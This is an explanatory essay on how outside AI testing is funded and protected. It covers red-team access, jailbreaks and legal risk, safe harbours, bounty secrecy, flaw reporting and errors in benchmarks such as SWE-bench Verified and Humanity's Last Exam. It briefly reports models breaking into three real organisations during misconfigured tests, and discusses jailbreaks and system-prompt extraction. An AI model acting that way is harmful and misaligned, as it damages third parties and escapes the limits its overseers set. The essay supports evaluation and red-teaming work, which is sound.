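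Safeguards can hide the cause of a result. If the tutor refuses to write an essay, an outsider usually can't tell whether the model itself declined or a separate filter stopped it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that researchers often need the model as it was before safety training, the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and a copy that doesn't change during the study. Companies rarely provide these. Even Anthropic's biology bounty gives testers a model with the same classifiers as the public version.

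A model without safeguards is also the one criminals would most want, so a company has good reason to lend it only to people it has vetted. But vetting also lets the company influence who examines the model. Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing an OpenAI employee helped people get into its access programmes, and wrote that applicants without connections might never hear back. Their evidence was informal discussions with colleagues who had chosen to do such research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up before starting. OpenAI also selects the members of its red-team network and commissions their work, which takes some of them as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

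A company can also withdraw access it has given. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. According to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. The pause was prudent, but it interrupted independent checks just when the public had most reason to want them. Outside testers will probably now have to show that their test environments are isolated from real systems.

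### Models that anyone can download

Testers can avoid most of these obstacles by choosing an open-weight model. They run it on their own hardware, so they have no account to lose, and only the cost of computing limits their queries. They can also examine the model's internal workings. Longpre and colleagues found that most outside red-teaming was on either Meta's Llama models, partly because their weights were open, or OpenAI's models, which were powerful and widely used.

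A downloaded model can still come with conditions. Llama 2's licence ended a user's right to the model if its outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit. Meta could not delete downloaded copies, but a researcher who helped an artist sue might have lost the legal right to use the model.

When a tester finds a serious flaw in a model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI can update ChatGPT for all its users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep theirs. The tester also may not know whom to warn, since many businesses could be running their own copies. A public warning would let honest operators add a filter, but it would also tell attackers which version to look for.

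### Legal risks

Terms of service are the most likely source of trouble for someone testing a closed model. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms for popular systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what red-teamers do, including jailbreaking, and allowed the company to close an account or sue. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

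The case they described publicly involved a co-author of the paper, the artist Reid Southen. He showed that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly banned him without a refund. In its terms, Midjourney warned users that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Some violations are also crimes. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy does not stop companies from suing. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".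 For example, someone who shows that an AI homework tutor gives worse help to pupils with foreign names has found a serious fault, but arguably not a security flaw.

Testers also worried about copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technological locks on copyrighted works, including software. If a chatbot's safeguards count as a lock, a jailbreak might be illegal. Researchers therefore asked the US Copyright Office to exempt work on the "trustworthiness" of AI, such as tests for biased or sexually explicit output.

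The U.S. Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024, largely because it thought the researchers did not need one. Section 1201 covers a lock only if people ordinarily have to supply something, such as a password, to get past it. The Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that chatbot safeguards do not work this way, since an almost infinite variety of prompts will pass them. A jailbreak prompt goes through the system the same way as any other. The Office also thought testers could open a new account after a ban, or pace their requests to stay within a rate limit, without violating section 1201.

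The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, mostly agreed but still supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 would forbid using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian of Congress, who issues the final rule, adopted the Office's recommendation in full. An official told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself, according to *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

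If a company threatens a tester under section 1201 for an ordinary jailbreak, the tester may still be able to use the decision to call the threat baseless, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. But the Copyright Office's reasoning doesn't protect testers from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Breaking encryption to study a model for bias is also probably still illegal, because the existing copyright exemption covers only security research.

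Supporters of the exemption gave the Office no specific example of research that section 1201 had stopped. They cited a jailbreak study that left out the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu from its main experiment because repeated attempts got the researchers' accounts suspended. They also cited Southen, who had opened two more accounts and finished his project. In both cases, companies obstructed research by closing accounts, and there is no sign that copyright law played a part. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, likewise attributed the problems to "third-party control of online platforms", as quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

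Even a small risk of a lawsuit can deter a volunteer. If a tester has a one in 1,000 chance of a $200,000 legal bill, the expected cost is $200, and most volunteers earn nothing to offset it. Large companies can afford such a bill, but a student would have good reason to pick a safer topic. Longpre and colleagues warned that uncertainty about repercussions could push researchers towards milder tests, such as studying text instead of images that might be more offensive.

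Researchers can ask the Copyright Office for an exemption again every three years. Petitions for the current round closed on 24 August 2026. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes for public comment, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Any resulting exemptions will last from October 2027 to October 2030.

### Safe harbours

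A *safe harbour* is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two such promises, one not to sue and one not to ban accounts, because protection from lawsuits is of little use to a tester who has lost their account.

Under the *legal safe harbour*, a company would treat good-faith testing as authorised, waive any terms of service that forbid it, and make no claim under section 1201. If someone else sued the tester, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. Under the *technical safe harbour*, it would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise testers' accounts, let suspended testers appeal, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. Testers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and leave other people's data alone.

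One objection to protecting testers is that a criminal could claim to be one. Longpre and colleagues answer that a court could look at what the person did afterwards, and someone who used a jailbreak without reporting it would have no protection. This works well for lawsuits, which take months, but less well for blocking accounts, because a company that sees someone asking about nerve agents has to decide quickly.

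Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities, government bodies and nonprofits approve testers in advance. Each organisation would give its testers access through its own account with the developer and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for researchers who wanted data from Meta's social networks. The arrangement would reduce developers' favouritism in choosing testers, but a university that answers for every tester may approve only its own staff. The arrangement would also do little for hobbyists like those Inie and colleagues interviewed, who found many of the early jailbreaks and had no institution behind them.

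Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft. At the time, Meta and Anthropic covered only traditional security research and kept sole discretion to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

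In January 2026 HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support testers if others sue them (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* clearly improves on policies that leave protection to a company's sole discretion, because a company may not decide by itself that someone acted in bad faith, or withdraw protection after the fact.

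The new safe harbour is optional, whereas HackerOne turns on its older one for ordinary security research by default. It also covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls. If a shop builds its chatbot on another company's model, a tester might have the shop's promise but not the model developer's. HackerOne's announcement includes no promise that testers' accounts will stay open, which on the evidence so far is the protection they need most.

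### What bounty participants may say

Participants in the biology bounties get permission and access, but they give up most of their right to talk about what they find. Anthropic lets them say that the programme exists and that they are taking part. Without its permission, they may not disclose jailbreaks (even ones it has fixed), test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models or the names of other participants. The terms also ban disclosing "any other information related to the Program".

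This last restriction is very broad. It appears to prevent a tester from saying that they tried for 100 hours and failed, although this would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. It would also stop a tester from complaining in public that Anthropic had wrongly rejected a submission.

Anthropic may use, store, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely, for safety research, model development and related purposes, and owes them nothing further. It could therefore describe a participant's attack in a paper while the participant still needed permission to discuss it.

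OpenAI's public description is shorter and at least as strict. OpenAI said the nondisclosure agreement for its GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. When it made the bounty permanent in July 2026, it kept the requirement to sign an agreement. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether testers may publish a jailbreak after a fix, or who may reuse their work. The agreement may settle both points, but people would want to know before applying.

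Anthropic is more permissive with people who report ordinary security flaws. According to its policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, the company supports "researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover" and asks only to coordinate the timing.

### How much to publish

Biology jailbreaks call for stricter rules than most security flaws. A universal jailbreak could help people get answers to questions its finder never asked. Care is needed even after a fix, because the jailbreak may still work on other companies' models, and a small change might make it work again on the fixed one. The test questions need protection too, because a list of the most useful things to ask about biological weapons would itself be dangerous.

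These dangers justify hiding the attacks and questions, but not everything else. If a company controls all information about a bounty, outsiders have only its word that the safeguards held. Other developers can't learn from the attacks, and academic testers have nothing to publish after months of work. Companies may also be slower to act without public scrutiny. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers reported a text-encoding flaw to several providers of language software, got little response, and found that most had not fixed it.

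In the safe harbour proposal, testers keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period after reporting it, usually 90 days, as is common for software. The prospect of publication would put some pressure on developers. This rule should work for most jailbreaks that produce insults or completed homework. It is a poor rule for flaws involving biology, because a developer may need longer than 90 days to retrain a model, and instructions for making a weapon remain just as dangerous after the period ends. For a downloaded model, the delay gives operators time to add filters but does not remove the flawed copies.

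A company can publish counts immediately without helping attackers. Anthropic has published figures for attempts, hours and successful attacks on its classifiers. Readers need the hours to interpret the number of successes, since one jailbreak in 50 hours of testing would be alarming, while one in 5,000 hours might be reassuring. They would also want to know how many reports the company rejected and why, and how many of the accepted flaws it has fixed. They would still have to trust the company's definitions, because the number of universal jailbreaks could depend on whether one that works on six questions out of eight qualifies.

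Developers could instead deposit the full attacks with a government institute, which could rerun them and confirm that the counts were accurate and the fixes worked. The UK and US institutes already received all the attacks from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The public would have to trust the institute, whose government might prefer to keep some attacks for its own use. A collection of working attacks would also be a valuable target for thieves. For biology, a deposit combined with published counts still seems the best of these options, because it gives someone outside the company a chance to catch mistakes without publishing the attacks.

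### One report for several companies

Testers who are free to report a flaw may not know where to send the report. *FLARE-AI*, by Longpre and colleagues, surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that many AI researchers did not know about the channels OpenAI and Anthropic already had. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while one run by the research organisation MITRE had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. There was also little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

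FLARE-AI is a free, open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. It accepts any kind of flaw, following the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* by Longpre and co-authors, which argued for flaw reporting by outsiders. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so the form directs those reporters to the proper authorities instead of taking the report.

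Other reporters describe the affected system, the flaw and its possible effects. They must fill in six fields and can complete up to 30, depending on their earlier answers. Developers told the researchers that, besides a model's name, they needed its version, how the reporter had accessed it and the reporter's location, because a model can behave differently inside another company's product and laws vary by country.

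The reporter can download the report and keep it private, or send it to any of dozens of AI developers, security agencies and databases of AI failures. FLARE-AI suggests recipients and produces a file that their software can read. By default, it does not store reports centrally, which avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws that someone could steal.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Security researchers among them tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before. They found confusing terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, which the designers then fixed. The changes made the form easier to use, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Several recipients have agreed to connect their systems to the form, and OpenAI, Anthropic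 and Google helped to develop it, so it has a better chance of adoption than one designed without them.

FLARE-AI could also spread the triage problem that overwhelmed curl, whose reviewers spent at least an hour and a half on a typical report. At that rate, one mistaken report sent to 20 organisations would take them at least 30 hours in total. The first organisation to check a report could save the others most of that time by sharing what it found, but competing AI companies may be reluctant to tell one another which attacks work on their models.

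## Paying for routine evaluation work

Checking a mistaken report takes hours of tedious work, and AI testing depends on many other jobs like it. For example, every new version of the imaginary homework tutor has to be tested on 200 requests for finished homework. Somebody has to run the test, read the answers, and decide which ones contain finished homework. Somebody also has to notice that request 83 is ambiguous, repair the script when a software update breaks it, and time some teachers on the same exercises for comparison with the tutor's speed. If the tutor refuses all 200 requests, somebody has to write up that result, although few people will want to read it.

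Inspect Evals, a free collection of AI tests that the UK AI Security Institute helped to found, is a good example of routine evaluation work. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining the collection. Volunteers who add a published test run leading models on part of it and compare their results with the original results. They have to investigate any gap of more than 5%, and such gaps are fairly common because papers often leave out the exact settings. To save money, volunteers often run only 10% to 20% of the questions or spend no more than $100. Whenever someone updates the code, someone else has to repeat the manual checks.

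Under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, contributors also run each new test from start to finish on a few samples, read transcripts where relevant, and change the version number if an edit could affect results. If they don't update the version number, two researchers may unknowingly compare scores from different versions of a test.

### Errors in well-known tests

Developers compare their models on standard tests called *benchmarks*, and some of the best-known have contained a surprising number of errors. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real bugs from open-source software, and automatic tests check its repairs. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

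OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit, in which OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that the problem description did not, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention.

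The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to be faulty. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and that every model it examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. Small gains near the top of the scale were therefore weak evidence of programming skill.

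OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited that benchmark too and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI released a revision in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

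METR measures AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. When METR (2026) revised its collection of 170 tasks in January, it removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. The revision also raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on six of the original 14 but on only five of the 31, and it estimated the times for the other 26.

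METR also recalculated its results for only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because some models were no longer publicly available. A test may be impossible to rerun after a company retires the model.

OpenAI, Epoch and METR deserve credit for publishing their own mistakes. These mistakes show that one round of checking before release isn't enough, and that someone needs to keep checking after the researchers who built a test have moved on. More money might not have prevented the mistakes, since three engineers had already checked every SWE-bench Verified problem.

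### Why bounties and prizes buy little upkeep

Bounties pay testers for finding unexpected failures, but much routine work is valuable because it shows that failures are rare. If the homework tutor refuses all 200 requests, the developer can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1.5% of similar requests. This is useful to know before releasing a new version, but the tester has no jailbreak to submit and no clear point at which the work succeeded.

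A tester who ran only 40 requests but claimed to have run 200 could report "no failures", so the sponsor has to check that they did the work.

Prizes have a similar bias towards new things. SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety with money from Schmidt Sciences, paid for new benchmarks that help assess or reduce risks from AI. It attracted nearly 100 submissions and awarded $250,000 to eight of them, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The center's *Work overview* lists three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000.

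One of the $50,000 prizes went to AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents stay useful and secure under attack. Invariant Labs had built it with ETH Zurich, released it the year before the prize, and presented it at a major conference. The money may have helped Invariant maintain AgentDojo, but it can't have been the reason for building it unless the developers expected to win.

The Center for AI Safety could have used the same $250,000 to pay ten part-time maintainers $25,000 each. That would have produced no new benchmarks and made for a less interesting announcement. A compromise would be to pay half of a $50,000 prize at once and the other half after two years, if the benchmark still runs and its authors have dealt with reported errors.

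Humanity's Last Exam shows that prizes attract new questions much more easily than they attract checks on those questions. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI wanted questions at the limit of human knowledge that leading models could not answer. Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed and competed for $500,000. According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers paid $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents the resulting 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects.

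The prize pool averaged $200 per question across all 2,500 questions, but reviewers did not have to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. The contest also favoured questions that models got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer meets that criterion very easily.

Scale AI offered a bounty until 21 March 2025 for significant errors in the questions of Humanity's Last Exam, partly to encourage people to look for less obvious problems. A few months later, the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that conflicted with published research, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers did their own check and put the figure at about 18%. Even if the lower figure is right, the bounty missed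 many errors.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), at Alibaba, then rechecked the whole exam. They accepted fewer than 700 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised more than 1,100, and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain. A revision does not necessarily mean that the original answer was wrong, and Alibaba has an interest in the outcome because its models are tested on this exam. Still, the bounty for individual errors had not produced a long, systematic recheck like this one.

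People stop checking for an error bounty before all the errors are found, partly because the work pays less as errors become rarer. Suppose a chemist needs an hour to check a question and earns $100 for each error. If 20% of the questions are wrong, the work pays $20 an hour on average. Once other people have found most of the errors and only 5% of the questions are still wrong, it pays $5 an hour. The chemist will sensibly stop, because the bounty pays nothing for confirming that the other 95% are right.

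### Payment per accepted task

METR and the UK AI Security Institute have both paid outsiders to build new test tasks. METR offered at least $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, so a good ten-hour task earned about $3,000. It could pay up to 50% more for a task that was unusual, relevant to a real threat and easy to run.

METR paid its full rate only for parts of a task with evidence that they worked, usually because someone else had tried them. It paid the full rate for a repeated step only the first time, and said it might pay a reduced rate after that if the repetition helped reduce random noise in the results. This second rule is fair when the payment is for new information about an agent, but a maintainer whose work is almost all repetition would earn very little under it.

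By the time METR closed the programme to new submissions on 18 November 2024, it had paid more than $100,000. At the basic rate, $100,000 would buy about 33 ten-hour tasks. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* gave no reason for stopping but invited people to develop tasks as contractors instead. METR may have found it easier to work closely with a few good developers than to review tasks from strangers.

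The UK AI Security Institute reduced the risk for builders by splitting its 2024 bounty into two stages. Applicants first submitted a design, which a member of the technical staff reviewed. If the institute liked the design, the applicant received feedback while building the task and £2,000 for computing costs. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for a successful task, or £3,000 to £15,000 in total. Someone with a poor idea would lose a few hours on a proposal instead of several weeks on a finished task. A builder who reached the second stage could still fail to earn the main payment.

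Open-source software offers a larger test of paying for routine work by the task. Jiayuan Zhou and colleagues studied 5,445 bounties that users offered on the Bountysource website for work on reported problems, including some too tedious to attract volunteers. The bounties totaled $406,425, an average of about $75. Developers were more likely to address a problem if someone offered the bounty early or if the project used bounties often. Money offered for long-standing problems was often wasted.

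These are correlations, and the oldest problems may have been the hardest. But $75 is very little for a job that a project's own developers have avoided for a year. Sponsors of AI tests would probably do better to offer a bounty for each repair as soon as someone reports the fault. They should also pay anyone who shows that a reported fault does not exist, since that person has done the same work.

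### Hourly pay and standing contracts

Timing skilled people as they do tasks suits hourly pay, because the result is useful whether they are fast or slow. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR recorded people's screens as they worked and gave bonuses for success and speed. On its longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR left the failed ones out of its time estimates.

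Bonuses for success and speed encourage people to try hard, but can also encourage them to give up on a task that is going badly. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR puts little weight on its data about how often people succeed, because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. When people give up, averaging only the successful runs can also underestimate how long a task takes. If two people finish in eight and ten hours and a third gives up after 12, the successful runs average nine hours, but the average for all three would have been at least ten if the third had finished. METR could reduce this bias by paying full hourly rates for long attempts and keeping the speed bonus small.

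Measuring the missing times would not be especially expensive. METR had 26 long tasks without them. If three people spent eight hours on each, the work would take 624 hours and cost $62,400 at $100 an hour. The true cost would be higher, since some tasks take longer than eight hours and many attempts fail, but it would still be modest compared with the prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam. Recruiting may be a bigger obstacle, because anyone skilled enough to provide a useful time usually has a full-time job.

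A contest can collect human results more cheaply, but they may be hard to interpret. Epoch AI held a team competition on a small part of FrontierMath. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems, and that 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%, more than the average team but less than all the teams combined. The article suggests that the most informative human score is somewhere between 30% and 50%, but acknowledges that this is ambiguous.

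Maintenance needs longer-term funding because nobody can predict when a test will break. Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, managed the Inspect Evals collection for the UK institute and appealed for money in autumn 2025. It reported that the collection had more than 90 tests and that its users included METR and the UK and US government institutes. Arcadia Impact had a three-month contract worth £53,000, which was enough for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, though it had asked for enough to pay three.

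Arcadia aimed to respond to bug reports and proposed changes within three days. It calculated that doing so more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week, but because of the shortage it expected to have less than 45. Users told Arcadia that they did not always trust the tests and had to recheck them themselves. An update to a widely used data library had stopped some tests from working. Other faults were harder to spot because the tests still ran but gave different results.

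Arcadia asked for another $50,000, which would have brought its three-month budget to £90,000. At that rate, a full service would cost £360,000 a year, or about £4,000 a year per test. Arcadia had an incentive to present its needs as urgent, but that is not much money if several organisations would otherwise each spend a week checking the same test. Individual donors provided the $50,000. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that a large funder should give the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

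Arcadia's estimate seems reasonable compared with other prices. Its full budget works out at £10,000 per person per month. A software developer seeking a grant through Manifund, a website for funding small projects, estimated about $15,000 for a month of full-time work on Inspect, the software these tests run on. That amount was meant to replace as much of an industry salary as possible.

Governments can sign much larger contracts. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a notice from the UK science department, records a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, which was chosen from 18 bids. The department weighted quality at 70% and price at 20%. The contract covers research and evaluations, but the notice doesn't specify how much of the money is for upkeep. Every contract that pays for new tests could protect upkeep by reserving a fixed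 share for it, perhaps 15%.

A *retainer*, a regular payment for being available, suits the most unpredictable work. Arcadia sometimes received requests that it had to answer within about 24 hours, often from organisations in the middle of testing a model. A freelancer paid only per repair might be busy that day, whereas someone on a retainer has already agreed to be available.

Inspect Evals also shows that volunteers need paid staff. Arcadia organised them into five-week groups with one manager for every five to ten engineers, and the engineers checked one another's work in pairs. Each contribution needed a review, so more volunteers meant more work for the staff. By November 2026 the nonprofit Generality Labs had taken over maintenance and accepted code only from people it had approved in advance, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Anyone else could report a fault and upload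 logs demonstrating it. As with curl, the maintainers probably preferred evidence they could check quickly to code they would have to read line by line.

### Authorship, awards and rewards for errors

Academics often value a publication more than a small fee, but journals rarely accept papers confirming an earlier result. The Institute for Replication, founded by the economist Abel Brodeur, gets around this by combining many checks into one paper. At its one-day "Replication Games", small teams each try to reproduce a recent study from its data and code, and participants can become co-authors of the combined paper.

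One such paper, by Brodeur and colleagues in 2024, covered 110 studies from leading economics and political science journals. The teams could reproduce more than 85% of the studies, and found coding errors in about a quarter, not counting minor problems. These overall rates interested many people, though almost nobody would have been interested in a single successful check. AI testers could publish a similar paper each year that reports every rerun of a set of safety tests and names everyone who did at least, say, 20 hours of checking.

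The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam also offered co-authorship, but to people who wrote accepted questions. If they had offered it on equal terms to anyone who thoroughly checked 20 questions, they might have caught more errors before publication. However, co-authorship means little to a hobbyist or a professional programmer, and an employer can learn very little from a list of 1,000 names about what any one person did.

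Symbolic awards cost even less. In an experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, the economist Jana Gallus randomly chose some of about 4,000 promising new editors to receive a public award with no monetary value. The award made them about 20% more likely to be active in the following month, and some of the effect lasted for a year. Most editors used pseudonyms, so they could hardly have wanted it for their careers.

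Gallus's results are encouraging for a project like Inspect Evals, which needs newcomers to come back. But the editors she studied had already chosen to contribute to Wikipedia and presumably enjoyed it, so her experiment doesn't show that a badge would persuade someone to grade 200 answers they would rather not read. An award is probably best used to thank people who are already paid fairly, particularly since praise doesn't seem to reduce people's enjoyment of the work, as payment sometimes does.

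ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, pays people to look for mistakes in published scientific papers, and its design is the closest to what AI benchmarks need. A reviewer receives up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, whether or not it contains mistakes, and a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the mistakes are. The authors must agree to the check. They receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The organisers set out to check about 100 papers over four years with 250,000 francs.

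The fixed fee solves the main problem with Scale AI's error bounty, because reviewers get paid even if they find nothing. The bonus gives them a reason to look hard but also to exaggerate, so somebody else has to decide how serious each error is. Authors can refuse to have their papers checked, so the papers in the programme may be more reliable than average. A benchmark's sponsor could avoid this selection bias by making checks a condition of funding.

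### A payment scheme for rerunning a test

The developer of the homework tutor could combine these ideas by hiring a grader to run the 200 requests on a new version and mark each answer as "finished homework" or "fine". It would mix in 20 hidden items, which are answers that experts have already marked, so the grader would read 220 answers. Careful grading would take three minutes per answer, or 11 hours, and running the test and writing up the result would take another hour. The developer would offer a flat fee of $360 however the tutor performs, which is $30 an hour if the grader works carefully.

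A careless grader who spends one minute on each answer would finish in four hours and 40 minutes. Suppose careful graders mark 95% of answers correctly and careless ones 75%. The developer makes two checks:

- The grader must mark at least 17 of the 20 hidden items correctly. A careful grader has a 98% chance of doing so and a careless one 23%.
- After the grader has finished, the developer picks 20 of the 200 real answers at random. Another person marks them without seeing the original marks, and an expert settles any disagreements. Again, the grader must have marked at least 17 correctly.

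A grader who fails either check loses the fee. The developer also pays $25 for each confirmed error in the test itself, such as an ambiguous request. Suppose the test has six errors, and a careful grader notices an average of three while a careless one notices 0.3.

| Payment rule | Careful grader, average pay | Per hour | Careless grader, average pay | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, no checks | $360 | $30 | $360 | $77 |
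| Flat fee and hidden items | $354 | $30 | $81 | $17 |
| Flat fee, hidden items and double-checking | $349 | $29 | $18 | $4 |
| All of these and the bonus for errors | $424 | $35 | $26 | $6 |

Without checks, careless work pays more than twice as much per hour as careful work. The hidden items alone reverse this, and the double-checking makes careless work pay almost nothing. The bonus pays careful graders for the extra attention, whether or not the tutor passes. If the developer instead paid for each answer marked "finished homework", graders would have a reason to mark doubtful answers as failures.

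The two checks catch different kinds of cheating. Someone who marked every answer "fine" without reading it would often pass the double-check, because most of the tutor's real answers probably are fine. They would fail on the hidden items if half of those contained finished homework. Someone who recognised the hidden items could mark those carefully and guess the rest, but would probably fail the double-check, because nobody knows in advance which answers the developer will pick. If they marked the rest "fine" instead of guessing, they could pass both checks, so the developer has to keep replacing the hidden items.

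These checks can deny pay to honest graders who are slightly less accurate. Someone who gets 90% of answers right has only about a 75% chance of passing both checks, and loses the pay for 12 hours of work if they fail either. The developer should double-check more answers before refusing to pay, and could pay new graders by the hour until they have learned the job.

Graders' mistakes, like those of the contests' automated judges, distort the result most when real failures are rare. If the tutor gave finished homework in ten of its 200 answers, a careful grader would report about 19 failures, of which only nine or ten would be real. A careless grader would report about 55. The developer should have someone reread every reported failure. Rereading the careful grader's 19 would take about an hour.

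With this extra hour, the job would cost the developer about $685: $424 for the grader, $60 for two hours of second marking, and perhaps $200 for two hours of an expert's time. The expert would spend much of that time deciding whether reported errors in the test were real, so the developer might limit each grader to ten such reports. Nearly 40% of the money would go to people other than the grader, and a sponsor that budgets only for grading will be tempted to skip the checks that make the grading trustworthy.

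### What AI systems can take over

AI systems can already do much of this work. A script can rerun a test whenever a new model appears, and language models can grade answers, as they do in Anthropic's biology bounty. AI can also look for errors in the tests themselves. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch believed most of these flags were right, but promised a thorough human review before it published corrected scores. It released the corrected set about a month later.

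OpenAI divided the work similarly when it investigated whether models had memorised SWE-bench Verified. It used GPT-5 to question each model for up to 15 turns per problem, and another model to rate how much memorisation the answers revealed. People then read the strongest cases that OpenAI published. Doing all the questioning by hand would have taken thousands of hours.

An AI reviewer tends to flag a question when its own answer differs from the official one. If both answers contain the same mistake, nobody notices. The corrections will mostly raise the score of the model that did the checking, because they remove questions where it was wrongly marked incorrect but leave those where it was wrongly marked correct. OpenAI's audit had the same limitation, since it examined only problems that o3 often failed. Using several companies' models would help, but they may share mistakes.

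People therefore need to check some of the problems that the AI did not flag. If an AI reviewer passes 230 problems and a mathematician finds no errors in a random 50 of them, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the rest are wrong. Those 50 checks are dull and will probably find nothing, so they should earn the same flat fee as other routine work. Planting a few known errors among them would show whether the mathematician was still checking carefully.

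AI can't replace people when the purpose is to find out how long people take. Timing people will become more expensive as models improve, because the tests will need longer tasks. Timing three people on one 40-hour task would take at least 120 hours and cost at least $12,000 at $100 an hour. Estimating the time is much cheaper, but METR would then be comparing its agents with an estimate instead of a measured time.

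## Funding tests that developers do not control

AI companies pay for much of the outside testing of their own models. A company that pays usually also chooses what to test, judges the results and decides who may publish them. Someone else could fill any of these four roles, and a tester's independence depends on who fills each one.

Suppose the developer of the homework tutor hires a teacher who has no other connection with the company. The developer asks her to test only algebra and keeps the right to approve anything she writes. She truthfully reports that the tutor did no algebra homework for students in her tests, but it may still write history essays for anyone who asks. Although she is outside the company, the developer's terms stopped her from looking for that problem and would have let the developer suppress her finding if she had discovered it.

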